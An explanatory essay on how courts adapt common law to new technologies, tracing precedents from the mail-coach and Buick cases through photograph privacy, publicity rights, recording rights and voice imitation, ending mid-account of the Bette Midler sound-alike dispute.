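# How courts apply existing law to new AI harms before legislatures act

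## How can a judge decide a case about a technology the law does not mention?

Courts in the United States regularly decide disputes about technologies that no statute mentions. They did so for photographs, sound recordings and motor cars, and they are now doing so for chatbots, AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and voice clones, which are synthetic voices that AI makes to sound like a particular person. A legislature can leave a new technology unaddressed indefinitely, but once an injured person sues, a court must decide whether the defendant owes damages. For this reason, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) describes the courts as a "default forum". Interim liability is the liability that judges impose under existing doctrines before a statute on the subject exists.

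### Common law, tort and precedent

Judges can apply existing law to a new technology because much of the law in English-speaking countries is common law, which judges make by deciding cases, rather than statutes, which legislatures pass. A common-law rule has no official wording, so lawyers find it by reading earlier decisions and working out what they have in common. Each of those decisions is a precedent. It binds a later court if it comes from a higher court in the same system and the facts that mattered to it are present again. A decision from anywhere else can only persuade. Even in a binding precedent, only what the earlier judges needed to say to decide their case is binding, not their asides or hypothetical examples.

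Most suits over injuries from new technology are tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The most important tort for accidents is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take the care that the law requires towards the injured person. White (2015), in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*, describes early nineteenth-century tort law as an "amorphous collection of civil actions" outside contract, which lawyers only later organised into a subject. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, attributes much of its later development to machines. Gifford argues that locomotives injured people so much more severely than horses had that judges replaced strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) with negligence, partly to protect industries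 they thought useful. Other historians, including Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman, have put more weight on which social class would bear the cost.

The United States has state courts and federal courts. Each state's highest court has the last word on that state's common law. Federal courts hear cases under federal statutes and the Constitution, but they also hear many suits between citizens of different states, and since 1938 they have had to apply state tort law in those suits. The same invention can therefore be subject to different common-law rules in different states, unless federal law displaces those rules, a result lawyers call preemption.

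### What a ruling at each stage decides

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges facts and names the legal wrongs they amount to. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the defendant broke no law even if the alleged facts are true. California state courts call this a demurrer. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a jury or a judge decides the facts, and the loser may appeal. Many cases settle before this process ends.

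On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. A judge who lets a lawsuit against an AI company go forward has found only that the company might have broken the law if those allegations are true. The plaintiff has not yet proved anything or won any money, and a trial judge's ruling on that point does not bind other courts.

An appeal court's ruling at the same early stage can be binding, and some famous tort decisions rest on facts that nobody proved. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman in Scotland said that she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to such a person, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove that the snail existed. Lord Atkin, one of the judges, saw an advantage in deciding a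 case on the written allegations alone. An older case, *Winterbottom v. Wright*, had been decided that way, so later lawyers knew precisely which question of law the court had answered.

### Five moves open to a judge

When no rule mentions a technology, a judge can apply an old rule unchanged, reason by analogy, redefine a legal category, read an old statute broadly, or reject the claim and leave the matter to the legislature.

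In most cases, a judge can simply apply an existing rule. Bennett Moses points out that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. When a buyer in Western Australia sued in 1980 over a misdescribed computer, the court decided the case under the ordinary rule on careless misstatements, because that rule applied regardless of what was being sold.

Judges reason by analogy when two existing rules could each apply to a new technology. By 1955, English courts treated a contract accepted by telephone as made when and where the acceptance arrived, while a posted acceptance followed a different rule. A dispute then arose over an acceptance sent by telex, a machine that sent typed messages instantly. Telex was as fast as the telephone but produced writing, like the post. The court applied the telephone rule, though Bennett Moses thinks there was a good argument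 for the postal rule. Scholars disagree about how well judges make such choices, but the choice depends on which similarity matters, and that depends on why the old rule exists.

A judge can go further and redraw a category, which changes what the rule covers. English landowners once owned the air above their land up to the heavens, which caused no trouble until people could fly. In 1815 a court narrowed the rule in a dispute over a board that overhung a garden, because otherwise a balloonist would trespass on every field he crossed. Judges can also widen a category. Conversion, the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own, developed around things like horses and wine barrels. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law extended it to an internet domain name that a registrar had mistakenly given away. Judges seldom acknowledge such changes openly.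 *Dynamic Tort Law* (Sharkey, 2023) treats *Kremen* as an example of what White and Kenneth Abraham, another historian of tort, call "cloaking", the convention of justifying a change in the language of precedent. The *Kremen* judges insisted that they had merely applied settled principles.

Judges have less room to extend a statute than to extend judge-made law, because they have to stay within the statute's words. Courts have still read the word "vehicle" to cover motor cars, and in 1925 an Australian judge decided that a radio broadcast counted as a performance in public under copyright law. But Bennett Moses imagines a rule that makes the driver of a horse-drawn carriage liable for hitting a pedestrian, even if the driver was careful. If a legislature had enacted that rule, it would probably apply only to horse-drawn carriages. If judges had made it, they could extend it to automobiles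 wherever the reason behind it, the danger of fast and heavy traffic to people on foot, still applied.

Finally, a judge can refuse to extend existing law. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), researchers had turned cells from a patient's cancerous spleen into a commercial cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court would not let him sue for conversion because it feared for medical research and thought the legislature should decide. It did allow a separate claim that his doctor had failed to disclose what he was doing. Refusal can look like abstention, but it leaves the plaintiff to bear the loss. The *Kremen* judges rejected the same plea to wait for the legislature. They reasoned that lawmakers could replace the courts' rule later, but until then the common law had to protect an owner whose property someone else had given away.

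### From the mail coach to the motor car

*An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948), by the Chicago law professor Edward Levi, gives the classic account of how these moves work together over time. It breaks reasoning by example into three steps. The judge sees a likeness between the present case and an earlier one, states the rule that decided the earlier one, and applies that rule to the present case. The rule changes in the process because the later judge chooses which likeness matters and restates the rule to fit. Levi's best-known illustration is a line of cases about who can sue when a badly made product hurts someone other than its buyer.

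In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it safe. Other contractors supplied the horses and hired Winterbottom to drive. In 1840 the coach broke down from hidden defects and threw him from his seat, laming him for life. Both barristers argued by analogy. Winterbottom's compared the coach to a musket sold to the government that bursts in a soldier's hands. Wright's cited a recent railway accident at Versailles and argued that if Winterbottom could sue, every victim there could sue the manufacturer of the defective axle. The Court of Exchequer found the second analogy more persuasive and ruled that Winterbottom could recover nothing. Lord Abinger feared "an infinity of actions", and Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it might as well go fifty.

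Liability for defective products began as a form of contract liability, so a victim needed a contract with the manufacturer (Historical Society of the New York Courts, *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*). Lawyers call this requirement privity of contract.

Ten years after *Winterbottom*, New York's highest court let a victim win without a contract with the seller, while keeping the general rule. A dealer named Winchester had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labeled as dandelion. It passed through two druggists to Mary Ann Thomas, who was ill and for a short time seemed likely to die from the poison. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), Chief Judge Ruggles accepted that if A builds a wagon badly and sells it to B, and it later overturns and injures D, D cannot sue A. But he reasoned that poison was different because the false label put human life in "imminent danger", and the danger was never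 likely to fall on Winchester's own customer, who would only resell the jar. Ruggles likened the seller to a man who puts a loaded gun into the hands of a child. The case had also gone to a jury, so Mrs. Thomas, unlike Winterbottom, had proved her facts, and she kept her damages.

New York now had a category, things imminently dangerous to life, and its judges spent sixty years deciding which objects belonged in it. They excluded the balance wheel of a circular saw (1870) and a steam boiler (1873). They included a painters' scaffold ninety feet high (1882), an exploding bottle of aerated water (1908) and a coffee urn (1909). Each object they added bore some resemblance to an earlier one, although the coffee urn had very little in common with a jar of poison.

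Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without inspecting it. Under the general rule, only the dealer could sue Buick. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) reviewed the earlier cases and restated their principle. He concluded that the exception for dangerous products covered anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", not only things made to destroy. If the manufacturer also knew that people other than the buyer would use the product without testing it again, it owed them care whatever the contract said. Buick had built a three-seat car to go fifty miles an hour and sold it to a dealer, the one person who was almost certain not to use it. The duty to protect life and limb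 no longer had to come from a contract: "We have put its source in the law," Cardozo wrote. He required the danger to be probable, not merely possible, and left open whether makers of component parts owed the same duty.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, and he had a good case on the wording of the precedents. MacPherson had been driving at eight miles an hour, a speed at which a defective wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and Ruggles had written in 1852 that the builder of the wagon was not liable. Bartlett thought the legislature should change the rule if it had become outdated. Cardozo wrote that some of the old illustrations "might be rejected to-day". He was free to reject the wagon example because it was only an illustration in a case about poison. A federal appeals court had ruled for a carmaker on very similar facts a year earlier, but its decision did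 not bind Cardozo's court, and he disagreed with it.

Levi saw these cases as the life cycle of a legal concept. In his account, judges form the concept by comparing cases, classify things under it for years, and abandon it once they have stretched it so far that the word no longer helps. After *MacPherson*, judges had less need to ask whether a product was dangerous by nature, since they could ask whether its maker should have foreseen the harm. The change had taken seventy-four years from the mail coach case and was still incomplete. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, argues that New York's mid-level appeal courts slowed the new rule's progress. In Britain, Lord Macmillan drew on both *Thomas* and *MacPherson* in the snail case, though neither was binding there.

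### Why most inventions cause no legal trouble

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that a technology directly creates legal problems only when it makes new forms of conduct possible, and that even then it often does not. The electric can opener saves time but requires no new rule. Traffic rules written before electric windows still apply to cars that have them. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt he could not decide a suit over a butter churn because he knew of no law about churns.

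Where new conduct does cause trouble, Bennett Moses finds four kinds of problem. One is that people may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the technology, as they did with railways and in vitro fertilisation. Judges can do little to meet that demand, because although they can make a careless user pay damages, they do not ban an invention on their own initiative or set up an agency to license it.

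Existing law may also be uncertain because the new thing fits two categories or none. Illinois judges first treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare when deciding who should pay for injured animals, then took the opposite view in a later case, and the railway won both times. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorce dispute over frozen embryos, a Tennessee trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife. The state's highest court held that they were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the couple's interests. Courts have also struggled to decide whether software is a product or a service, and the question has arisen again with chatbots.

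A third problem arises when a rule plainly applies, or plainly does not, and the result defeats the rule's purpose. Courts used to admit business records as evidence only if they were original entries. Computers overwrite original entries and produce printouts, so many judges changed the rule to admit them. Judges had less freedom to adapt the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects people whose impairment "limits" a major life activity. The Supreme Court emphasized the present tense, so workers an employer rejected because of a genetic risk of future illness probably fell outside the Act, and Congress passed a separate statute for them in 2008.

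Finally, a rule may become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed. Cardozo thought this had happened to the rule in the carriage cases, which he called "precedents drawn from the days of travel by stage coach", and he could change it because judges had made it. Courts usually have to leave an obsolete statute for the legislature to change. In 1872 California enacted a conclusive presumption that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. By the 1930s parties to paternity suits were using blood tests as evidence, but California did not amend the presumption to allow for them until 1980.

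## How did courts respond to the camera and the phonograph?

The camera and the phonograph let strangers reproduce a person's face or performance and sell the copies without taking anything that the law clearly treated as that person's. The first plaintiffs therefore alleged breach of contract, breach of confidence or theft of property, and judges had to decide how far those claims extended. Most American states eventually adopted a new tort to cover photographs. Courts disagreed about recorded sound for most of the twentieth century, and Congress settled the main questions piece by piece.

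### A royal catalogue and a Christmas card

The English law that American lawyers later applied to photographs came from a case about etchings. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert made etchings of their children, friends and dogs for their own amusement and kept the plates locked up. When they sent some plates to a printer in Windsor, one of his workmen apparently printed extra copies for himself. A man named Judge bought them, wrote a catalogue describing sixty-three etchings, and planned an exhibition with a publisher named Strange. When Albert sued, Strange gave up the exhibition but insisted he could still sell the catalogue, which reproduced none of the pictures.

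In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (High Court of Chancery, 1849), Lord Chancellor Cottenham stopped the catalogue on two grounds. He compared the etchings to unpublished manuscripts, which belonged to their authors, and reasoned that describing them had the same effect as copying them, because a description also told the public about work its author had chosen to withhold. He also assumed that the impressions had reached Judge through a breach of trust, confidence or contract, since Strange offered no innocent explanation. These grounds were enough to stop a publisher who had never dealt with the royal family. But they protected something Albert had made and kept private, and a person's face is neither a composition nor a secret. Albert's own lawyers distinguished the etchings from a house or a tree in a park, which anyone could see and draw.

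*Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888) applied the idea of confidence to photography. Mrs. Pollard had her portrait taken at a shop in Rochester, England, and the photographer later offered it for sale as a Christmas card. Nobody gave evidence of what the two had agreed. According to *A Photographic Case*, an 1889 report in New Zealand's Temuka Leader, Mr. Justice North presumed an ordinary transaction and read into it a promise to make prints for the customer only. He banned the sales permanently. He compared the photographer to a tradesman who breaks a bargain, a comparison that worked as long as photographers needed the sitter's cooperation. North recognized this limit during argument, when he asked Pollard's barrister whether someone who took a picture "on the sly" could exhibit it. The barrister answered that there would then be no trust or contract to enforce.

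In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that cameras had become fast enough to photograph people without their knowledge, so tort law would have to protect them where contract law no longer could. They argued that judges had already been protecting privacy under the name of property. For example, if a husband wrote in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening, they thought a court would stop a stranger from publishing that fact as well as the diary's wording, even though the fact is not a literary work. They concluded that the real principle was an "inviolate personality", which should protect people's faces as well as their letters and should apply to any modern device that recorded scenes or sounds. The right would not cover matters of public interest or anything a person had agreed to publish.

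Warren and Brandeis thought judges could recognize a right to privacy without a legislature because the principle was already in the cases. They read those cases generously. They quoted Lord Cottenham as saying that "privacy is the right invaded", but he wrote this while explaining why an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) could not wait. He decided the case on property and breach of confidence.

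### Flour in New York, life insurance in Georgia

Abigail Roberson was a teenager in Rochester, New York, when the Franklin Mills Company put her portrait on about 25,000 advertisements under the words "Flour of the Family". The advertisements hung in stores, warehouses and saloons. She sued the mill and the Rochester Folding Box Company for $15,000 and an injunction, alleging that people who recognized her had jeered at her until she fell ill and took to her bed. The lower courts let her suit proceed, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected it by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902).

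Chief Judge Alton Parker found that the English precedents all rested on property, contract or breach of trust, and none on hurt feelings. He also worried about where a right to be let alone would end. If it barred a portrait on a flour poster, he thought, it would also have to bar a portrait in a newspaper, a written description and even an insult. A legislature could forbid the use of pictures in advertising, but Parker believed that a court had to decide on a principle and apply it to every case it covered. He noted that a humiliating advertisement might be libel, but Roberson had not claimed that, and everyone agreed that the likeness was good.

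Judge John Gray, dissenting, thought a court could draw the line at advertising. He accepted that people would have to put up with strangers photographing them, which he called an "irrepressible feature of the social evolution", but not with strangers using the pictures for gain. He compared Roberson's face to an unpublished letter or lecture, and reasoned that any value it had was hers until she gave it away. The comparison explained why it was wrong for the mill to profit from her picture, but it fitted her actual complaint of humiliation less well.

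The ruling caused an outcry. Kornstein (2006) recounts in *The Roberson Privacy Controversy* that Judge Denis O'Brien, one of the majority, took the rare step of defending the ruling in a law review, where he repeated that anyone who wanted new law should ask the legislature. At its next session, in 1903, the legislature made it a crime and a civil wrong to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. A year later Parker, who was running for president, complained that photographers would not leave him alone. Roberson wrote to remind him that "you have no such right as that which you assert", and the *New York Times* put her letter on its front page.

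New York's legislators had done little more than solve Roberson's problem. Their law did not mention voices until the legislature added them in 1995, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, an online guide to the state's law.

Georgia had no such statute when a similar case reached its courts. Paolo Pavesich, an artist, had found his photograph in an *Atlanta Constitution* advertisement for life insurance, beside a picture of a sickly, badly dressed man who had supposedly failed to buy any. The caption had Pavesich praising a policy he had never owned. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously held that he could sue. *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (Allen, 2012) notes that it was the first state high court to recognize a freestanding privacy tort in the common law.

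Justice Cobb conceded that Parker had read the precedents correctly but disagreed about what followed. If a case was "new in principle", he wrote, only a legislature could help, but if it was new only "in instance", judges had a duty to apply the existing principle. This test is less firm than it sounds, because almost any case is new only in instance if the judge states the principle broadly enough. Cobb stated his very broadly, starting from natural law and the old common-law rights to personal security and liberty, then collecting rules against eavesdropping, needless noise and unreasonable searches that he thought all assumed a right to be let alone. He also accused earlier judges of avoiding a new principle by straining old ones, much the same habit that White and Abraham call cloaking.

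In his most persuasive comparison, Cobb wrote that the insurance company had no more right to display Pavesich's features in an advertisement than to make him stand on exhibition in person. This explained how even a flattering portrait could injure its subject, which Parker had found hard to see. Cobb addressed the fear of endless litigation by ruling only on advertisements, which he thought expressed no idea or opinion and so had no claim to freedom of speech. He did not decide what newspapers could do with pictures of public figures.

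The two cases differed somewhat because the false caption also gave Pavesich a claim for libel. The court upheld that claim too, so he might have won damages without any new right. Pavesich had not yet proved anything, because the trial judge had dismissed his suit on a demurrer. Even so, in Kornstein's view, other states followed Georgia over time and New York became the exception.

### Baseball cards and a human cannonball

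The right to be let alone did little for people who made their living from public attention. Haelan Laboratories, a chewing-gum company, had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs with its gum. Its rival Topps knew this and got permission from some of the same players. Topps argued that New York's right of privacy was personal and could not be transferred. If so, the players had sold Haelan only a promise not to sue it, and Haelan had no claim against anyone else.

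The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from privacy, a man has a right in the "publicity value of his photograph" and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He called this a "right of publicity". Cobb had used the same phrase in 1905 for a person's freedom to appear in public, but Frank meant something a person could sell. He reasoned that well-known players were not hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements, and that they would earn little from those advertisements unless they could stop other advertisers from using their pictures.

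Frank was in effect treating a famous face as a business asset, though he said it made no difference whether anyone called it property, since the word only meant that courts would enforce a claim worth money. This was candid but a little circular, because an exclusive license was worth money largely because courts would enforce it. He described the players' trade accurately but gave less attention to what happens when someone else owns a right that began as protection for the person. The case was between two gum companies fighting over the players' pictures, and no player was a party to it.

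Chief Judge Swan had joined Frank only on the narrower ground that Topps could be liable for persuading players to break their contracts. Frank was also predicting how New York's courts would rule, and he was wrong. In *Stephano v. News Group Publications, Inc.* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals held that the 1903 statute was the only source of such rights in the state. The plaintiff was a model whose picture in a bomber jacket had appeared in a magazine's shopping column. The court agreed that the statute protected people who sought publicity as well as those who avoided it, but it ruled against him because it considered the column news. By then, other states had adopted the right Frank thought existed in New York.

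The U.S. Supreme Court considered a right of publicity in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed an act of about fifteen seconds in which a cannon fired him into a net some 200 feet away. A freelance reporter filmed it at an Ohio county fair, and a television station broadcast the whole act. Ohio's highest court held that the press had a privilege to report matters of public interest. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, did not excuse the station from liability under Ohio law.

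The Court compared the right of publicity to copyright and patent law, according to *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.*, Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case. Those laws reward people for creating things, and the comparison suited Zacchini because his living depended on people coming to see him, even though this fair charged no separate fee to watch. The comparison is less helpful when an advertiser uses a celebrity's face or a comedian mimics a celebrity, because nobody has broadcast an entire act and the celebrity usually didn't become famous in order to sell the right to a likeness.

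### Why a piano roll was not a copy

Zacchini complained about the use of his performance. Musicians had made similar complaints since the 1930s, but the Supreme Court's first major dispute over mechanical music concerned composers. White-Smith, a music publisher, owned the copyright in two songs. The Apollo Company sold player pianos and the perforated paper rolls that made them play those songs, and it paid White-Smith nothing. The copyright statute gave White-Smith the sole right to copy the songs, so the case depended on whether a roll was a copy.

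In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court decided that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the music it played. Justice William Day defined a copy of a piece of music as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Musicians could not read a roll as they read sheet music, so he treated it as part of the machine. He noted that lower courts had already ruled this way and that Congress had since amended the copyright law without changing the result. He also saw that a ruling for the music publisher would make music-box cylinders and phonograph records copies too.

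The comparison with sheet music fitted the trade Congress knew when it wrote the statute, but it did not account for the fact that people bought rolls to hear the song. Factories were already making more than a million rolls a year. Justice Holmes agreed with the outcome only because of the earlier decisions. He wrote that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduced the same "collocation of sounds" ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow.

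In 1909, Congress gave composers control over mechanical reproduction of their music, but with a condition that a judge could not easily have invented. Once a composer had allowed one company to record a song, any other company could record it too for two cents a copy. Legislators feared a monopoly because the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had signed exclusive agreements with many publishers in case composers won the right. The law gave no rights in the recording to the performers or the company that made it.

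### Who could play a record, and who could copy it?

Performers who wanted protection therefore had to look to the common law, and they found an argument in a dispute about news. During the First World War, the International News Service (INS) copied stories from the Associated Press's bulletin boards and from early editions of East Coast newspapers, then telegraphed them to its own customers. Some of those customers could print the stories in the West as early as the Associated Press's own members. Nobody could copyright the facts, but in *INS v. AP* (1918) the Supreme Court stopped the practice while the news was fresh. Justice Mahlon Pitney compared INS to someone trying to "reap where it has not sown".

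The farming comparison showed why it was unfair to let a rival live off expensive work, but it set no obvious limit, since most businesses profit from something that others began. Brandeis, by now a justice, dissented. He had earlier wanted judges to protect privacy without waiting for legislation, but he thought that published news was "free as the air to common use", and that courts could not carry out the investigations or write the detailed rules that a new property right would need. The Court had decided the case under a general federal common law that it abandoned in 1938, so the ruling is no longer binding, but state judges kept using the idea.

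Fred Waring was one of the first musicians to benefit. His orchestra's records carried the label "Not Licensed for Radio Broadcast", but WDAS, a Philadelphia station, played them anyway. In *Waring v. WDAS* (1937), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for Waring. It compared a musician who gives a song a distinctive interpretation to an author, and the label to a restriction that a seller can place on land. It also relied on *INS*, because the station was using Waring's records to compete with his own paid broadcasts. A concurring judge, George Maxey, would have relied on the right of privacy instead.

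The Pennsylvania judges saw that a record played on the radio could replace a live orchestra, while records played at home had not been much of a threat. Their comparison between restrictions on records and restrictions on land was weaker, because people who buy goods normally expect to use them as they like, whatever the label says. After a federal court applied the Pennsylvania rule in North Carolina in 1939, that state's legislature abolished performers' right to restrict the broadcast of records that had been sold.

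Paul Whiteman, another bandleader, lost on similar facts in *RCA v. Whiteman* (1940). Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit compared a record to a published book and reasoned that any common-law property Whiteman had in his performance ended when he let the record company sell copies to the public. Hand added that copyright only stopped people from copying, and the station had only played the record. He also confined *INS* to its facts and wrote that judges had no means of knowing whether low earnings from records were discouraging conductors from working. His reasoning was consistent, but the copyright statute protected published books and not recorded performances, so Whiteman was left without protection.

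Ten years later, in *Metropolitan Opera v. Wagner-Nichols* (1950), a New York trial court was more willing to help. The Metropolitan Opera had sold Columbia Records the exclusive right to record its performances and a radio network the right to broadcast them. The Wagner-Nichols Recorder Corporation recorded the broadcasts and sold the discs. The court stopped the sales. It held that a broadcast did not release the performance to the public for every purpose, and it read *INS* as protecting anything of commercial value from unfair taking, even when the parties did not compete directly.

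One can reconcile this ruling with Hand's because Wagner-Nichols had copied the performances, while Whiteman's station had only played them. In 1955, over Hand's dissent, the Second Circuit went further and accepted that New York law protected records from copying even after they were sold. The comparison with stolen goods suited pirated discs, but it set no end date for the protection. A record company's common-law claim might therefore never expire, even though a songwriter's copyright did under the federal statute.

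Cheap tape copying then made piracy a larger business, and California made it a crime. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), defendants convicted of copying commercial recordings argued that federal law displaced the state's. They relied on two 1964 Supreme Court rulings that had allowed competitors to copy lamps that did not qualify for a patent. They reasoned that if Congress had given recordings no copyright, it must have meant to let anyone copy them.

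The Supreme Court upheld the convictions five to four. Chief Justice Burger thought the lamps were different because Congress had set out what deserved a patent and what did not, but had left recordings alone. The dissenters thought Congress had made a choice in both cases. The ruling let states keep protecting old recordings, with no national rule on what the protection included or how long it lasted.

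### The recordings Congress left behind

Congress had meanwhile given recordings their own federal copyright, but only those made on or after February 15, 1972. The new right stopped people from copying a recording, but not from playing it on the radio or hiring other musicians to imitate it, so Bette Midler and Tom Waits later had to use state law against advertisers who imitated their voices.

Older recordings stayed under state law. The cut-off became more important in 1995, when Congress gave the owners of newer recordings a right over digital performances, which came to include satellite and internet radio. A satellite station then owed money under federal law for playing a 1973 recording but not a 1967 one.

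Two members of the Turtles, who recorded "Happy Together" in 1967, owned their old recordings through a company called Flo & Eddie. In 2013 the company sued the satellite broadcaster Sirius XM in California, New York and Florida, and courts again faced the question on which Pennsylvania's judges and Hand had disagreed. Trial judges in California and New York ruled for the company in 2014. New York's highest court disagreed in 2016, holding that the state's common law protected old recordings from copying but had never given their owners control over who played them. The judges pointed out that record companies had not claimed such a right for decades, and thought a legislature could better judge how it would affect broadcasters and listeners.

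Florida's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2017. In California, Flo & Eddie relied on a statute that gave the owner of an old recording "exclusive ownership", which the trial judge had read to include the right to play it. In 2021 a federal appeals court traced the phrase to an 1872 law and concluded that nobody at the time would have understood it that way, so Flo & Eddie had now lost in all three states.

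By then Congress had settled most of the matter for later uses through the Music Modernization Act of 2018. The Act gave owners of recordings made before 1972 federal remedies against unauthorized copying and digital performance, displaced many of the overlapping state claims, and set the end dates that the common law had lacked. Protection for recordings published before 1923 ended at the close of 2021, and protection for the newest pre-1972 recordings lasts until February 2067. Congress did not extend the new right to ordinary AM and FM radio, so a station that did today what WDAS did to Fred Waring would still owe his orchestra nothing under federal law.

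## How did imitating a voice become a tort?

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets people imitate a recording, so advertisers could license a hit song from whoever owned the composition, then pay an unknown singer to perform it the way the star had. For *Commercial Sound-Alikes*, Salvo (1988) interviewed people in the New York jingle trade about the savings. A well-known performer received an average of $25,000 to $30,000 for singing in a television campaign that did not use their name or picture, while the union rate for a solo singer started at $250 per commercial, plus payments for repeats. One producer said clients asked him to imitate a particular hit record 35 to 40 percent of the time.

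Performers had been suing over imitations of their voices since at least the 1930s, and for decades they mostly lost. In *Gardella v. Log Cabin Products Co.* (1937), a singer who performed as Aunt Jemima complained that advertisers had failed to reach a deal with her and then hired Eva Taylor to imitate her on the radio. The Second Circuit treated this as two claims, that the imitation deceived listeners and that it was bad enough to hurt her reputation. It reversed her trial court victory because she had not proved the deception.

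### A duck with a comedian's voice

The comedian Bert Lahr had more success with much the same complaints. He alleged that an actor who specialized in imitating him had voiced the cartoon duck in a television commercial for Lestoil, a household cleaner. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the First Circuit revived it in *Bert Lahr v. Adell Chemical Co., Inc.* (1962), though not on privacy grounds. Massachusetts courts had avoided recognizing a privacy right, and New York's 1903 statute covered only a "name, portrait or picture". Lahr argued that his voice was in effect his name, but the court thought the legislature would have used broader words if it had meant to cover voices.

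The court instead let him proceed with two older torts. One was defamation, because people who believed Lahr had sunk to anonymous commercials might think less of him as a performer. He could not also complain that the duck was a poor imitation, because he would be arguing both that listeners mistook the duck's voice for his and that it did not sound like him.

The other was unfair competition, which usually means passing off one's goods as somebody else's. Adell sold cleaner and Lahr was a comedian, but Judge Aldrich reasoned that the imitator was competing with Lahr and that Adell had paid him to do it. The commercial was worth more because viewers thought they were hearing Lahr, and it might reduce public demand for Lahr himself. The comparison with passing off explained the deception well, but the argument about lost demand was weaker and would not help a performer who never worked in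 advertising.

Aldrich was ruling on the complaint alone, and he wanted a trial to test Lahr's description of himself as unique. English judges had faced almost the same facts three years earlier in *Sim v. Heinz* and refused a temporary ban, but they did not suggest that the claim itself was bad.

### Three defeats and two lamps

Two years after the Lahr ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Sears v. Stiffel* and *Compco v. Day-Brite*, the lamp cases that the record pirates in *Goldstein* later relied on. The Court treated a design without a patent much like one whose patent had expired, so a state could not use its unfair competition law to stop a rival from copying it. Some judges applied this reasoning to performances and concluded that a state could not protect singers from imitators when Congress had chosen not to.

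Two early lawsuits over imitation failed. In *Davis v. Trans World Airlines* (1969), the five singers of the 5th Dimension sued TWA, which had licensed their hit "Up, Up and Away" and given it new words, for imitating their style and arrangement. They lost in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. A year later Nancy Sinatra lost to Goodyear, which had paid a very substantial sum to use "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" in tire commercials. She alleged that the women in the commercials copied her voice, style and appearance. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought she was actually claiming the song, which belonged to someone else, and said she could have bought the rights if she wanted to stop others from singing it. The judges also questioned whether anyone would have recognized her voice in a different song.

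Shirley Booth played the title role in the television comedy *Hazel*, which was based on a cartoon. According to Hoffman's case summary, *Booth v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, Colgate licensed the character from the cartoonist and advertised laundry detergent with an animated Hazel voiced by another actress. Booth sued for $4 million. In *Booth v. Colgate-Palmolive Company* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that neither New York's unfair competition law nor federal trademark law protected her from the imitation of her voice.

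In all three cases the advertiser had already paid for the song or the character, and the comparison with lamps fit that part of the dispute. It fit Lahr's complaint that audiences mistook the imitator for him less well. Even under the lamp cases, states kept some power to stop sellers from confusing the public about where a product came from.

### A backup singer and a Lincoln Mercury

In 1985 Young & Rubicam, the agency behind the Goodyear campaign, was making nineteen commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars. Each used a song from the seventies to remind young professionals of college. The agency wanted the original singers but could not get them for ten of the commercials, so it hired sound-alikes. Bette Midler's manager declined after learning that the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much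 as possible like Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance". Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

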